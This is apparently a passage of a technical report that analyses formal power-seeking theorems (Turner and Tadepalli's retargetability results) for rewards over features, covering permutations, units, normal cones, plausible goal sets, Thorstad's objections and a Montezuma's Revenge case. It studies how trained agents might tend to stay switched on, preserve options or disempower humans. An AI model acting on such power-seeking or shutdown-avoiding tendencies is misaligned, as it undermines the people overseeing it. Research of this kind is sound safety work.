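Swapping x and y turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which is available on the right, so B contains a copy of A. But the same swap turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), where there is no square. To satisfy the condition, φ would have to send the square at (2, 0) there, so Turner's proposition doesn't apply. The tendency towards going right still has strength 1.

If both weights are positive, going right is better in both orders of the weights, because the agent can reach (2, 1). If the weights are negative and unequal, going up is better when y has the weight closer to zero, and going right is better when x does (own count). Going right is then better in exactly half the orders, which meets the bound of 1/2. Rewards over squares would give a strength of 3, since the agent can settle on three squares to the right and one above. With two features, the strength can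 be at most 1.

The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the sets of feature totals to match. It is a shortcut for people who already know a symmetry of the environment. When the condition fails, the sets can differ, as they do when the agent chooses between going left into negative coordinates and going right into positive ones.

### How this relates to MDP homomorphisms

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of when two parts of an environment are equivalent, based on the MDP homomorphism. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed this idea in the early 2000s as a way to shrink a decision problem before solving it. A homomorphism maps the states and actions of a large MDP to those of a smaller one, merging some of the states. It must preserve rewards and the probability of moving into each merged group. An optimal policy for the small MDP then yields an optimal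 policy for the large one.

If the map is one to one, it is an isomorphism. Turner uses a version that considers only transitions, not rewards. Two states are similar if an isomorphism from the environment to itself maps one to the other. This holds exactly when some permutation of the states turns the set of visit distributions available from one into the set available from the other. Similar states have equal POWER if the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution.

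A commuting feature map need not respect transitions. In the shape gridworld, the feature map commutes with the swap but gives the two blank squares the same features. One of these squares leads to the triangle, and the other leads to the circle and the star. A homomorphism could not merge them, because where the merged square led would depend on which of the two the agent was in.

| Relation | What has to match | What it preserves |
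|---|---|---|
| isomorphism of transitions | each transition probability, state by state | sets of visit distributions, after relabelling |
| MDP homomorphism | rewards, and the probability of entering each merged group | the best value and an optimal policy |
| commuting feature map | features only | copies of one option set in another |

A homomorphism preserves the solution for a given reward, but it can change the strength of a power-seeking theorem, which comes from counting rewards. Merging the 1,000 living outcomes into one is a valid homomorphism if they are all terminal and have the same reward. The merged problem has the same solution as the original for every reward that depends only on being dead or alive, but it has one living outcome to permute instead of 1,000. Applying the theorem to the merged problem therefore gives the strength for rewards that are the same for all merged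 outcomes, which can be much lower than the strength for all rewards.

The theorems predict a tendency towards one side only when the symmetry is imperfect. If an isomorphism exchanged everything on the left with everything on the right, and the feature map commuted with it, each side would contain a copy of the other and neither would be favoured. In the shape gridworld, the swap fits the left side into the right but leaves the star unmatched, which is why the right is favoured.

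### Checking a given environment

In practice one can work through the following steps, which combine the conditions above.

1. Decide which totals matter: final-step, average or discounted. It is tempting to use averages for any agent with γ close to 1. Turner proves that for almost all rewards over states, the long-run options that are best on average are also the ones that are optimal as γ approaches 1. The proof relies on the fact that different long-run options almost never have exactly equal value. With features they often do. If the agent can reach a key in one step on the left or in two on the right, the averages tie for every weight, but at any γ between 0 and 1 a positive weight makes left strictly better (own example).

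2. List the distinct feature totals in A, in B and among any other options. If every total in A is also in B, A is never strictly better. This happens, for instance, when the features record only the parcels a robot holds, and a robot that stays on can get every collection of parcels that it could have had when switched off. If the two lists are identical, every goal ties. Turner and Tadepalli note that under their definition a set contains any number of copies of itself, so in this case the tendency formally has every strength and predicts nothing.

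3. If the lists are short, search for feature swaps directly and skip the states. Only permutations that undo themselves can qualify. There are 10 of these for four features and 9,496 for ten, including the one that changes nothing (own count), so a computer can try them all.

4. If the lists are too long, start from a known swap of states and check the commutation condition. With one-hot features, compare class sizes first. The condition has to hold on every state that some option visits if the result is to cover several copies and a larger menu. Holding on A's states alone is enough for a single copy, provided that σ undoes itself.

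5. For a strength of n, confirm that each of the n feature swaps leaves the other copies unchanged and maps the full set of totals onto itself. An answer above k − 1 means that there is a mistake or that the sets are identical.

6. If no swap works, look for a counterexample before concluding that the tendency is absent. A single weight vector is enough, if more of its permutations strictly favour A than strictly favour B. Without one, the question remains open, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

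All six steps treat every weight vector as plausible.

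## How signs and units of features affect the result

Two sides of an environment can look like mirror images and still fail the test for a copy. Turner gives a small gridworld in which the features are again the agent's coordinates, with weights α1 and α2. From (0, 0) the agent can go left to (−1, 0) and on to (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and on to (1, 1). The average totals on each side are:

- left: (−1, 0) and (−1, −1);
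- right: (1, 0) and (1, 1).

With two features, the only possible swap exchanges x and y. It turns the left set into {(0, −1), (−1, −1)}, and neither point is available on the right, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With weights (−1, −1), the agent gets 2 per step at (−1, −1) on the left, but at best −1 on the right. Exchanging two equal weights changes nothing, so this weight vector is the only member of its orbit, and it favours left. The orbit of (1, 1) also has a single member, which favours right. Since a tendency has to hold in every orbit, there is none in either direction.

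The best total on the right is α1, plus α2 if α2 is positive. The best total on the left is −α1, minus α2 if α2 is negative. The right is therefore ahead by 2α1 + α2 whatever the sign of α2, so the agent goes right when 2α1 + α2 is positive and left when it is negative (own derivation). The agent goes right with weights (3, −2) and left with (−2, 3), so that orbit splits evenly. It goes right with weights 3 and 1 in either order, and left with −3 and −1 in either order.

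A permutation moves weights from one feature to another but doesn't change their signs. An agent with negative weights on two features still has negative weights on both after they are swapped, and it will look for the most negative feature values it can reach.

### Reversing signs

Turner and Tadepalli build orbits from permutations alone, but the counting argument works for any set of reversible changes to a goal, as long as each change turns goals that favour A into goals that favour B and no two changes lead to the same goal. For example, one could reverse the sign of every weight, so that the agent dislikes whatever it liked before.

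In the coordinate gridworld, reversing all signs turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which maps the left set onto the right set. Going right under weights α is then worth as much as going left under −α. For every goal that favours right, the goal with negated weights favours left by the same margin, so neither side is favoured overall.

| Changes allowed | Goals in the family | Favour right | Favour left |
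|---|---|---|---|
| swap the weights | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 2 | 0 |
| swap the weights | (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) | 0 | 2 |
| reverse both signs | (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| swap the weights and change any signs | (±3, ±1) and (±1, ±3) | 4 | 4 |

These counts are my own. The last row stays even because any family that contains −α whenever it contains α splits into pairs of α and −α. Reversing only the sign of x would not prove this, since it turns (−1, −1) into (1, −1), a square the agent can't reach.

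If only positive weights count, right wins every time, because 2α1 + α2 is then always positive. Swapping two positive weights gives two positive weights, so this restriction is compatible with the original theorem, and the theorem holds trivially: no goal favours left, so there is nothing to retarget. If only negative weights count, left wins every time. The same two sets of totals thus support an even split, a certain win for right or a certain win for left, depending on which goals one is prepared to treat as variants of each other. (Which weights a designer might plausibly choose is a separate matter.)

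Allowing sign changes can still leave an uneven split. The shape gridworld has one shape on the left and two on the right. Giving the shapes weights of 3, 2 and 1, in any order and with any signs, makes 48 goals. Going right is strictly better for 28 of them and going left for 14, while the 6 with only negative weights tie (own count). Reversing signs keeps the 2:1 ratio here because it doesn't map one side onto the other. The triangle feature, for example, is 1 when the agent stands on a triangle and 0 otherwise, never −1.

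### StarCraft II and Minecraft

Turner applies the same reasoning to two video games. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. Turner imagines training a neural network by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each game equal to a weighted sum of the resources the agent then holds. The opponent's policy, the network's architecture and the other details of training stay the same, and only the weights vary. There are three cases:

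- If all the weights are zero, every game earns the same reward. Training changes nothing, and the network, which started out playing at random, soon loses to any reasonable opponent.
- If all the weights are negative, the network quickly learns to throw away what it has and to collect nothing more. After that it is indifferent to whether it loses.
- If at least one weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as possible, and for that it has to stay in the game.

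In Minecraft, players dig up blocks of material and build with them. Turner's reward is α1 times the amount of iron ore in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two days of game time, plus α2 times the amount of coal. If both weights are zero, the agent again learns nothing. If they are negative, it doesn't hoard anything in chests and gets very little other signal to learn from. If the nearby chests start out empty, an agent that wanders off or dies on the first day still gets the best possible score (own observation). With a positive weight and a good enough learning process, the agent tends to stay alive.

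A permutation keeps the number of positive weights the same, so no orbit mixes these cases. The theorem adds little in the third case, because no goal with a positive weight makes a capable agent give up, so there is no need to check whether the goal's permuted versions are plausible. Turner concedes that one could have reached the same conclusions without the theory. These are thought experiments, not training runs, and they assume that the learning process can find the behaviour the reward favours.

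If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that all of them are negative shrinks as the number of features grows. At least one weight is positive with probability 3/4 for two features and 1,023/1,024 for ten (own arithmetic). These probabilities don't apply when someone deliberately writes a reward that only penalises things, because the signs are then not random.

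### When shedding resources takes power

A reader of Turner's argument doubted that negative weights remove the incentive to seek power. Suppose a player starts with a large stock of resources and wants to finish with none, while an opponent tries to prevent this. The player might do best to cripple the opponent before spending everything, and crippling the opponent may require building up a lot of strength. Even without an opponent, the player might build factories to spend its stock faster. The reader compared this to losing chess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces, and recalled reading that its early moves look much like those in ordinary chess.

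Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent policy and the ordinary game, in which players start with few resources and the agent can finish by building a unit or two. He said he hadn't meant his remark as a general claim, and agreed that negative weights could reward power-seeking in other conceivable games, so their effect has to be judged for each game.

The reply is correct but incomplete. In the formalism, an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment's transition rule, so it helps determine which feature totals the agent can reach. Changing the opponent therefore changes the option sets, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose an agent has 50 units of a resource. If it leaves its opponent alone, the opponent wrecks its factories and the agent finishes with 20 units unspent. If it defeats the opponent, it can either spend everything and finish with 0 or keep gathering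 and finish with 80. Defeating the opponent is better under either weight, since it is worth 80 rather than 20 when the weight is 1, and 0 rather than −20 when the weight is −1 (own example).

The result in this example depends on 20 lying between 0 and 80. If every total in A is a weighted average of totals in B, no feature weights, whatever their signs, can make A strictly better than B. This is because the value of an average is the average of the values, which can't exceed the largest of them (own derivation). An agent gains this kind of advantage when it can both raise and lower a resource, while in Turner's StarCraft II example the agent can reach zero without winning.

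### The same reward in different units

Signs have a meaning that doesn't depend on notation, but permutations also rely on the unit of each feature, which does depend on notation.

Suppose option A leaves an agent with two boots and option B leaves it with one torch, so their feature vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1). If each boot has weight 3 and each torch has weight 4, A is worth 6 and B is worth 4. Swapping the weights makes A worth 8 and B worth 3, so A is worth more under both weightings in the orbit.

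If we now count boots in pairs, A offers (1, 0), and a reward of 3 per boot becomes 6 per pair. A is still worth 6 and B is still worth 4, so the reward is unchanged. But the weights are now (6, 4), and swapping them gives (4, 6), which favours B.

| Boots counted | A offers | Weights for the same reward | Swapped weights | A after the swap | B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singly | (2, 0) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 8 | 3 |
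| in pairs | (1, 0) | (6, 4) | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 |
| in fours | (1/2, 0) | (12, 4) | (4, 12) | 2 | 12 |

The swap leads to a different goal in each row. Under the first row's goal, a boot is worth 4 and a torch 3. Under the second's, a boot is worth 2 and a torch 6, and under the third's, a boot is worth 1 and a torch 12 (own arithmetic).

With positive weights, changing the unit of a feature can change the direction of a tendency. When boots are counted singly, two weights that differ by less than a factor of 2 favour A in both orders. If they differ by more, one order favours A and the other favours B, so overall there is a tendency of strength 1 towards A. When boots are counted in pairs, the option sets are exact copies and neither side has an advantage. When they are counted in fours, the tendency is towards B. If negative weights are also included, the tendencies in the first and third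 rows disappear, because both orders of −3 and −4 favour B when boots are counted singly (own derivation).

This problem doesn't arise for rewards over states, because every entry of a visit distribution counts visits. Features can be distances, temperatures or sums of money, which have no natural unit. Even item counts depend on a choice of unit, since a game could record arrows singly or by the quiver. Swapping two feature weights in effect treats one unit of the first feature as comparable to one unit of the second. Results that depend only on signs are less sensitive to the choice of unit. In the coordinate gridworld, for example, measuring y in tenths would still leave the two sides evenly matched under sign reversal, and going right would still be better for all positive weights.

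Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that permuting an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave, since it acts on the values it has. He suggests that the permuted goals are most naturally read as ones the agent could easily have had if its designers had built or trained it slightly differently. Units add to the difficulty, because the theorem takes them as given. It therefore can't be used to determine whether an agent that values boots at 3 and torches at 4 could easily have valued them at 4 and 3, at 2 and 6, or neither.

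Decision analysts face a version of the same problem when they don't know how much weight a client puts on each objective. Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* compares two products that score 20 and 44 for reputation and earn 2 euros and 1 euro per unit sold. It compares them by max regret, the largest amount by which an option could fall short of the best one under any admissible weights. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1, and fit one preference the client has already stated. When earnings are measured in euros, the first product has a max regret of 4 and the second of 1, so the second looks safer. In cents, the figures are about 19 and 100, so the first looks safer. The order reverses because the condition that the weights add up to 1 picks out a different set of preferences when the units change. The example doesn't involve permutations.

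One remedy is to rescale every feature so that its values span the same range. Wilson points out that this still leaves a good deal to judgement, since an extra option that nobody would choose can change the range. In the boots example, this rule makes the unit a pair of boots, so that A offers 1 and B offers 0. Adding an option that takes two boots from the agent doubles the range, so the unit becomes four boots. For positive weights, there is then a tendency towards B, where before there was none towards either option (own example).

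Moving a feature's zero point matters less than changing its unit, but it can mislead anyone searching for copies. Suppose the triangle feature in the shape gridworld is 1 higher on every square. Every average total rises by (1, 0, 0), so for given weights all options gain the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Yet the left set is now {(2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0)}, and swapping triangle and circle turns (2, 0, 0) into (0, 2, 0), which the right doesn't offer. The copies are gone, even though right still beats left exactly as often as before (own derivation). It is therefore worth subtracting any constant offset from the features before concluding that no copy exists.

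### Counting directions instead of permutations

For an optimal agent, one can avoid permutations altogether and ask what share of all weight vectors makes a given option best. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so only the direction of α matters. An option with total x is optimal for exactly those weights α for which

α · (z − x) ≤ 0 for every total z on the menu.

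These weights form the normal cone of x. If all directions are equally likely, the chance that x is optimal is the share of directions that lie in its cone. Geometers call this share the external angle at x. *Beta polytopes and Poisson polyhedra* (2018) defines it using a vector of independent standard normal draws, which is equally likely to point in any direction.

With two features, we can draw the cones on a circle. Suppose the agent can leave with boots, (1, 0), a torch, (0, 1), or nothing, (0, 0). An arrow from the centre represents the weights, and its angle is measured anticlockwise from the boots axis.

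- Leaving with nothing is best when neither weight is positive. The arrow then points somewhere between 180° and 270°, which is 1/4 of the circle.
- The boots are best when their weight is at least zero and at least that of the torch. This covers the 135° from −90° to 45°, or 3/8 of the circle.
- The torch is best in the remaining 135°, from 45° to 180°, which is also 3/8.

The shares add up to 1 because some option is always best, and ties occur only on the boundaries between cones. If we count each boot separately, the total for boots becomes (2, 0), and the boundary between boots and torch moves from 45° to about 63°, where the weight of a torch is twice that of a boot.

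| Boots counted | Boots best | Torch best | Nothing best |
|---|---|---|---|
| singly | 42.6% | 32.4% | 25% |
| in pairs | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| in fours | 32.4% | 42.6% | 25% |

Drawing directions evenly also depends on the choice of units, because it gives every weight the same spread around zero. If the weight on a single boot has a spread of 1, the weight on a pair has a spread of 2, so the weights can't all have equal spreads in both units (own arithmetic).

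Kabluchko and Schange (2025), in *Angles of orthocentric simplices*, calculate external angles for triangles of this kind and their higher-dimensional counterparts. If the agent can have some amount of one of d features, or nothing, the corner at zero always gets a share of 1/2^d, because that is the chance that all d weights are negative. Changing the units does not affect this chance, but the shares of the other corners depend on the scale of each feature.

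If there are only two options, each is best in exactly half of all directions, whatever the units, because the boundary between them is a straight line through the centre. The split between two sets of options can also stay the same when the units change. In the coordinate gridworld, (1, 1) is best in 32.4 per cent of directions and (1, 0) in 17.6 per cent, so the right has exactly half in total. If y is measured in tenths, the shares become 46.9 and 3.1 per cent, and the total is still half (own arithmetic).

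This stability depends on including negative weights. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describe a decision-analysis method in which weights are non-negative and add up to 1. An option's rank acceptability index for first place is the probability that it comes first, which depends on the distribution the analyst assumes over the weights. When nothing is known about the client's preferences, many analysts treat all such weights as equally likely. Under that assumption, in a choice between boots and torch alone, the boots come first with probability 2/3 if we count them singly, 1/2 in pairs and 1/3 in fours. If we instead draw directions evenly between the two positive axes, the 2/3 becomes 70 per cent (own arithmetic), so there is more than one impartial distribution even over positive weights.

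In the shape gridworld, changing a feature's units can raise the right's share of directions while weakening the guarantee from permutations. If each shape counts as 1, right and left have the same strict shares as before, about 58 and 29 per cent. A designer could also record a star as 2, since a different weight can make up for the change. The right's share then rises to 62.5 per cent and the left's falls to 25 per cent. But swapping triangle and star no longer produces a copy, because it turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1) and the right now has (0, 0, 2). Only one copy is left, so the guaranteed share of each orbit drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If the triangle counts as 2 instead, there are no copies and no guarantee, but the right is still ahead by 50 per cent to 37.5 (own arithmetic).

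The normal-cone method thus gives the actual share, both where the theorem gives only a lower bound and where it gives no result. However, it assumes one particular distribution over weights, while a guarantee for every orbit holds for any distribution that is symmetric in the features. The method also covers only optimal agents. Exact angles are hard to compute in many dimensions, as Kabluchko and Schange note, but the share is easy to estimate if one can solve the environment for a given reward. One can draw 10,000 weight vectors with independent normal entries, find the best option for each, and count how often each option is best. The estimate should be within about one percentage point of the true share (own arithmetic). Repeating this with some features doubled or halved shows how much the result depends on the choice of units.

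## Which feature weights count as plausible goals

Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 5 points for each parcel and takes away 20 for each collision. Swapping the two weights makes the robot lose 20 points per parcel and gain 5 per collision. A designer is unlikely to want the swapped weights, but most of the counts so far treat them the same as the original ones.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can leave such goals out because it counts only the members of an orbit that lie in Θ. But retargetability includes a closure condition, which requires the n B-favouring counterparts of each plausible A-favouring goal to be plausible too. Goals that already favour B need no counterparts, and permutations that the proof doesn't use may map plausible goals outside Θ.

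### The four conditions of Lemma B.7

Lemma B.7 in the 2022 paper gives a way to check that a procedure is retargetable. One chooses n swaps φ1, …, φn for each orbit, and n sets B1, …, Bn, which are usually the copies of A inside B. The procedure gives each set a score under each goal, such as the probability of picking from that set. There are four conditions:

1. If a goal favours A, then after the swap φi the set Bi scores at least as high as A did before.
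2. If a goal favours A, the swapped goal is in Θ.
3. Bi never scores higher than B as a whole.
4. If a goal favours B, the swap φi doesn't lower the score of any other set Bj.

The first and third conditions ensure that each swap moves the procedure from A to B. The second requires the set of plausible goals to be closed under the swaps. The fourth prevents two different swaps from leading to the same goal. Turner and Tadepalli's small decision function, with strength 1 instead of 2, breaks only the fourth condition, because two of its A-favouring goals lead to the same goal when swapped.

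Read literally, the first condition is slightly too weak. Suppose an orbit has two goals. Under the first, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Under the second, both score 1. If B serves as the copy, all four conditions hold, yet one goal favours A and none favours B. The proof relies on a stronger version that applies the first condition to every goal in the orbit that lies in Θ, whichever side the goal favours. Rules based only on expected utility satisfy this version when B contains n copies of A and the swaps map the whole menu onto itself (own derivation).

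For such rules, checking the feature totals is enough to verify the first, third and fourth conditions, and only the second depends on what people might want.

### Testing small sets of weights

Suppose an agent can finish with a key (option A) or with either a sword or a torch (option B). Each item has its own weight. B contains two copies of A, so the tendency toward B has strength 2 if every weight vector is plausible. The table, which uses this report's own counts, shows what happens to the weights 3, 2 and 1 under different restrictions on which vectors are plausible.

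| Plausible weights | Orderings left | Key is best | Sword or torch is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| all positive | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| key above sword and torch | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| key above sword | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| sword above key and torch | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| torch above sword | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Requiring positive weights changes nothing, because the set of goals with positive weights is closed. If the key must always have the highest weight, the set is not closed, because both remaining goals favour the key and their counterparts are excluded. Requiring only that the key have a higher weight than the sword is enough to reverse the ratio to 2 to 1 in favour of the key. If the sword must always have the highest weight, many permutations also turn plausible goals into excluded ones, but closure holds trivially because no plausible goal favours the key.

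The last row shows that the lemma is narrower than the theorem. The only ordering that favours the key gives it a weight of 3, the torch 2 and the sword 1. Swapping the key's and sword's weights would put the sword above the torch, which this set rules out, so one of the lemma's two obvious swaps fails. But the definition of retargetability allows any permutation. Moving the key's weight to the torch, the torch's to the sword and the sword's to the key gives a plausible goal that favours the torch. This permutation and the swap of key and torch together restore a strength of 2 (own derivation).

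A fixed penalty on a feature can weaken the result. Suppose torches are dangerous, so their weight is always negative, while the key and the sword have positive weights. With weights of 2, 1 and −1, only two orderings remain, one that favours the key and one that favours the sword. The strength falls from 2 to 1 because we can no longer take a goal that favours the key and move the key's weight to the torch. A penalty on something that none of the swaps involves, such as damage to the building, doesn't weaken the result if both options cause the same amount of damage.

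The damage penalty does matter if only one option causes damage. Suppose fetching the sword or the torch causes one unit of damage, fetching the key causes none, and the items have weights of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. If a unit of damage subtracts half a point, B still scores higher than the key in four of the six orderings. If it subtracts 1.5 points, the key scores higher in four, and above 2 points the key scores higher in all six. Closure still holds because every permutation of the item weights is plausible, but B no longer contains a copy of A. With item weights of 30, 20 and 10, subtracting 1.5 points changes none of the results, so there is no tendency either way over all positive item weights. These counts are my own.

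Real reward functions often combine restrictions of this kind. If four items always earn points and two hazards always lose them, only 4! × 2! = 48 of the 720 permutations of six different weights remain plausible (own arithmetic).

### Why a larger set can help or hurt

Making more goals plausible may supply a missing counterpart, or it may add a goal that lacks counterparts of its own. Both happen if we build up the full orbit of 3, 2 and 1 one goal at a time (own counts):

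| Goal added (key, sword, torch) | Best item | Goals for A so far | Goals for B so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | key | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 1) | sword | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 3) | torch | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 2) | key | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3, 2) | sword | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 1, 3) | torch | 2 | 4 |

The tendency reaches strength 2 when the third goal is added, falls below 2 with the fourth, and returns to 2 with the sixth. Someone arguing for a tendency therefore can't assume that a larger set Θ is a safer choice.

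Turner and Tadepalli point out that adding goals to Θ can't balance the all-zero weight vector, because it is alone in its orbit. The agent learns nothing from training on it, so it may stay where it started. If staying there counts as A, the orbit has one goal for A and none for B, and the result fails for any Θ that includes the zero vector. Leaving this vector out doesn't matter if the weights come from a continuous distribution, because it has probability zero. But if the agent also learns nothing from very small weights, there is a region of such goals, which can have positive probability (own observation).

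### From shares of an orbit to probabilities

Even with a closed set, shares of an orbit can differ greatly from probabilities. Without the torch, for example, the agent finishes with either a key (A) or a sword (B). Their weights could be set by drawing two numbers independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and giving the larger one to the key with probability 9/10. A designer who knows that keys open doors might well choose weights in roughly this way.

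Every pair of weights between 0 and 1 can still occur, so the set is closed. Each orbit of two different weights has one member that favours the key and one that favours the sword. But the member that favours the key has 90 per cent of the orbit's probability, so an optimal agent takes the key nine times out of ten (own example).

The stronger the tendency, the more lopsided the prior has to be to overturn it. If no A-favouring goal is more than r times as likely as any of its n different B-favouring counterparts, each counterpart has at least 1/r of that goal's probability. The odds of B over A are then at least n/r to 1 (own derivation). In the example, n is 1 and r is 9, so the bound is 1 to 9, which matches the odds already calculated.

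The prior matters much more for rewards over features than for rewards over states. With 1,000 copies, a prior that makes A-favouring goals 100 times as likely as their counterparts still leaves B ahead by at least 10 to 1. But with four item weights, copies can guarantee a strength of at most 3, so a factor of 3 reduces the guaranteed odds to even, and any larger factor could put A ahead.

If r is 1, shares turn directly into probabilities. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) requires this by drawing an agent's utility function from a permutation-invariant distribution, in which relabelling the outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. Its first result for permuted option sets is weak, because a random agent may still be equally likely to choose either set. For a strict result, the paper requires a permuted copy of the smaller set to lie in the interior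 of the larger one.

Permuting whole priors, as the 2021 results allow, doesn't remove the problem. In the key and sword example, the original prior favours the key, but the permuted prior gives the larger number to the sword with probability 9/10. The guaranteed share of 1/2 is therefore correct, but it doesn't show which prior describes real designers.

### Goals that designers could set and goals they would set

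Thorstad's central complaint about the theorems' assumptions is what he calls designer neutrality. Turner and colleagues assume little about designers except that the agent has some reward function. But to judge how dangerous AI systems will be, we need to know what happens given the choices people will actually make. A theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Thorstad accepts that choosing a safe reward function might be hard, but thinks that claim needs a separate argument.

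One of his examples has an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. The true moral values put helping first, but if the four values are all different, 18 of their 24 permutations put one of the three bad options first (own count). The number of bad options gives us no reason to think that a moderately decent agent will pick one. If every plausible goal puts helping first, Θ contains none of those 18 permutations, so it isn't closed under permutation, just as it isn't when the key always has the highest weight.

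Thorstad raises a similar point about a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe and each region has a weight. If the region where humans live has a low weight, the agent drains it. But the weights come from outside the model, and Thorstad sees no reason why designers wouldn't give the human region a high weight, in which case the agent would prefer to move resources towards humans.

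He also presents a dilemma about the counting. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. The states stand for harmless activities such as counting sheep. If there are enough of them, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. One can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but then it matters how agents evaluate states, and the simple count no longer applies. Or one can accept the conclusion, but then designers have an easy way to keep agents from doing harm.

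Rewards over features allow the first reply without giving up counting. If the features record only items and Dreamland has none, every state in Dreamland has a feature total of zero. If the agent can also finish with no items elsewhere, Dreamland is never strictly better, however many states it contains (own derivation). Thorstad's objection still applies to the inputs, since someone has to decide which features the goal distinguishes and which weights are plausible.

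Turner thinks people can specify objectives flexibly enough for closure to hold in the situations that matter. This is a judgement that he doesn't back with a survey of reward functions, but it has some support. The weights in a weighted sum of features are ordinary numbers, so a designer who can enter 5 for a sword and 2 for a key can also swap them. Turner and Tadepalli add that people must be able to direct a useful general agent to many different tasks. Both points concern the goals people could set, while Thorstad asks which goals they would set, and a goal can be easy to write down but still very unlikely. The two positions are compatible, and Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents.

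Thorstad's evidence is also indirect. He cites studies in which existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements, and argues that we can't assume more capable systems would fail to see why disempowering humanity is wrong. This supports a claim about what systems understand, but he leaves open whether they would act on that understanding. He doesn't examine a sample of real reward functions either.

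With features, one can at least consider each swap separately. Exchanging the weights of a parcel and a collision gives a goal that no company would want. But if a robot earns 5 points for being switched off and 1 for each parcel it delivers, exchanging the weights gives 5 points per parcel and 1 for being off, which is an ordinary goal for a delivery robot. In this case the goal that favours shutdown is the odd one, and closure is easy to defend. A cautious designer could still require that being off after a shutdown request always earns more than any number of parcels, and if every designer did so, the swapped goal would drop out of Θ (own example). Whether designers do this is an empirical question, and so is whether a trained agent ends up with the weights they chose.

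## Montezuma's Revenge: rewards over the final screen and over items

Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge twice, first for goals that can assign a separate value to each screen, and then for goals that can assign value only to four kinds of item. In this 1984 platform game, the player explores a temple full of traps, starting on a platform in the first room with a ladder below and a key to the left. At each step the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. The usual score gives points for picking up items, opening doors and completing the level.

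This analysis replaces the usual score with a reward that depends only on what the screen shows at step 1,000. The question is whether an agent that maximises such a reward leaves the first room before then. Leaving preserves the agent's options because every item except the first key is in another room. The agent can stay in the first room without dying, so the example is about keeping options open rather than survival.

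### Screens that the agent can see only after leaving

A leave screen is one that the agent can see at step 1,000 only if it has left the first room. Every other screen that it can see at that step is a stay screen. A leave screen can still show the first room. For example, if the final screen shows that room with a sword in the inventory, the agent must have left to get the sword.

Suppose the reward function can assign any number to any screen. The agent finds the reachable final screen with the highest reward, choosing at random if several tie, and then follows a randomly chosen policy that leads to it. The game is deterministic, so the agent can aim for a specific screen. In a game with chance events, it would have to choose between probability distributions over final screens. Turner and Tadepalli expect the analysis to be similar in that case, but they don't carry it out.

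Their Proposition C.4 gives a tendency of strength n towards leave screens, where n is the number of leave screens divided by the number of stay screens, rounded down. The proof divides the leave screens into blocks, each the same size as the set of stay screens. For each block, one relabelling swaps the stay screens with that block and keeps every other screen fixed. Each block is therefore a copy of the stay screens, and no swap affects another block.

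With 3 stay screens and 8 leave screens, the leave screens form two blocks of 3, with 2 left over. The strength is 2, so at least 2/3 of each orbit weakly prefers a leave screen. If all 11 screens have different rewards, the best one is a leave screen in 8/11 of the arrangements, or about 73 per cent (own arithmetic). Rounding down weakens the bound only slightly when there are many blocks. If there are fewer leave screens than stay screens, n is 0 and the proposition gives no useful bound. This would happen after only a few steps, when the agent has had no time to get out.

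Turner and Tadepalli don't compute either count. They argue that there are far more leave screens because an agent that leaves can see more rooms, inventories and point totals. They call this part of the argument semi-formal and never give n a value.

A rough model shows how these factors multiply. Suppose each room can show 1,000 arrangements of the player and the enemies, and an agent that stays can hold a key or nothing. That gives 2,000 stay screens. If leaving adds three rooms and a sword, the agent can see four rooms with four possible inventories, or 16,000 screens. The other 14,000 are leave screens, so the strength is 14,000/2,000 = 7. With ten rooms and 16 inventories, it would be 79 (own arithmetic).

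In the first version of this model, an agent that ignored its reward and picked one of the 16,000 final screens at random would pick a leave screen with probability 7/8. (Turner and Tadepalli distinguish this from acting at random, comparing it to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.) A maximiser whose screens all have different rewards also picks a leave screen in 7/8 of each orbit, because the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any screen. In this case, all we learn from the theorem is how many screens there are on each side.

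The counts also depend on what the game displays. If the designers hid the score counter, many screens that differ only in score would become identical. The value of n would probably change, even though the agent could still do everything it could before (own observation).

### From the final screen to what the agent did

Proposition C.4 is about final screens, while the original question was whether the agent leaves the first room. The final screen doesn't always show this, because an agent can leave and come back. For example, an agent could open a door, look into the next room, return and wait. Its final screen would show the first room with an open door. An agent that opened the door but never went through it could end on the same screen, so that screen counts as a stay screen even though the first agent left.

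Lemma C.5 deals with this by means of two inequalities, which hold for any way of choosing policies:

- the probability that the agent never leaves is at most the probability that it ends on a stay screen;
- the probability that it ends on a leave screen is at most the probability that it has left.

By definition, an agent that never leaves can only end on a stay screen, and an agent that ends on a leave screen must have left.

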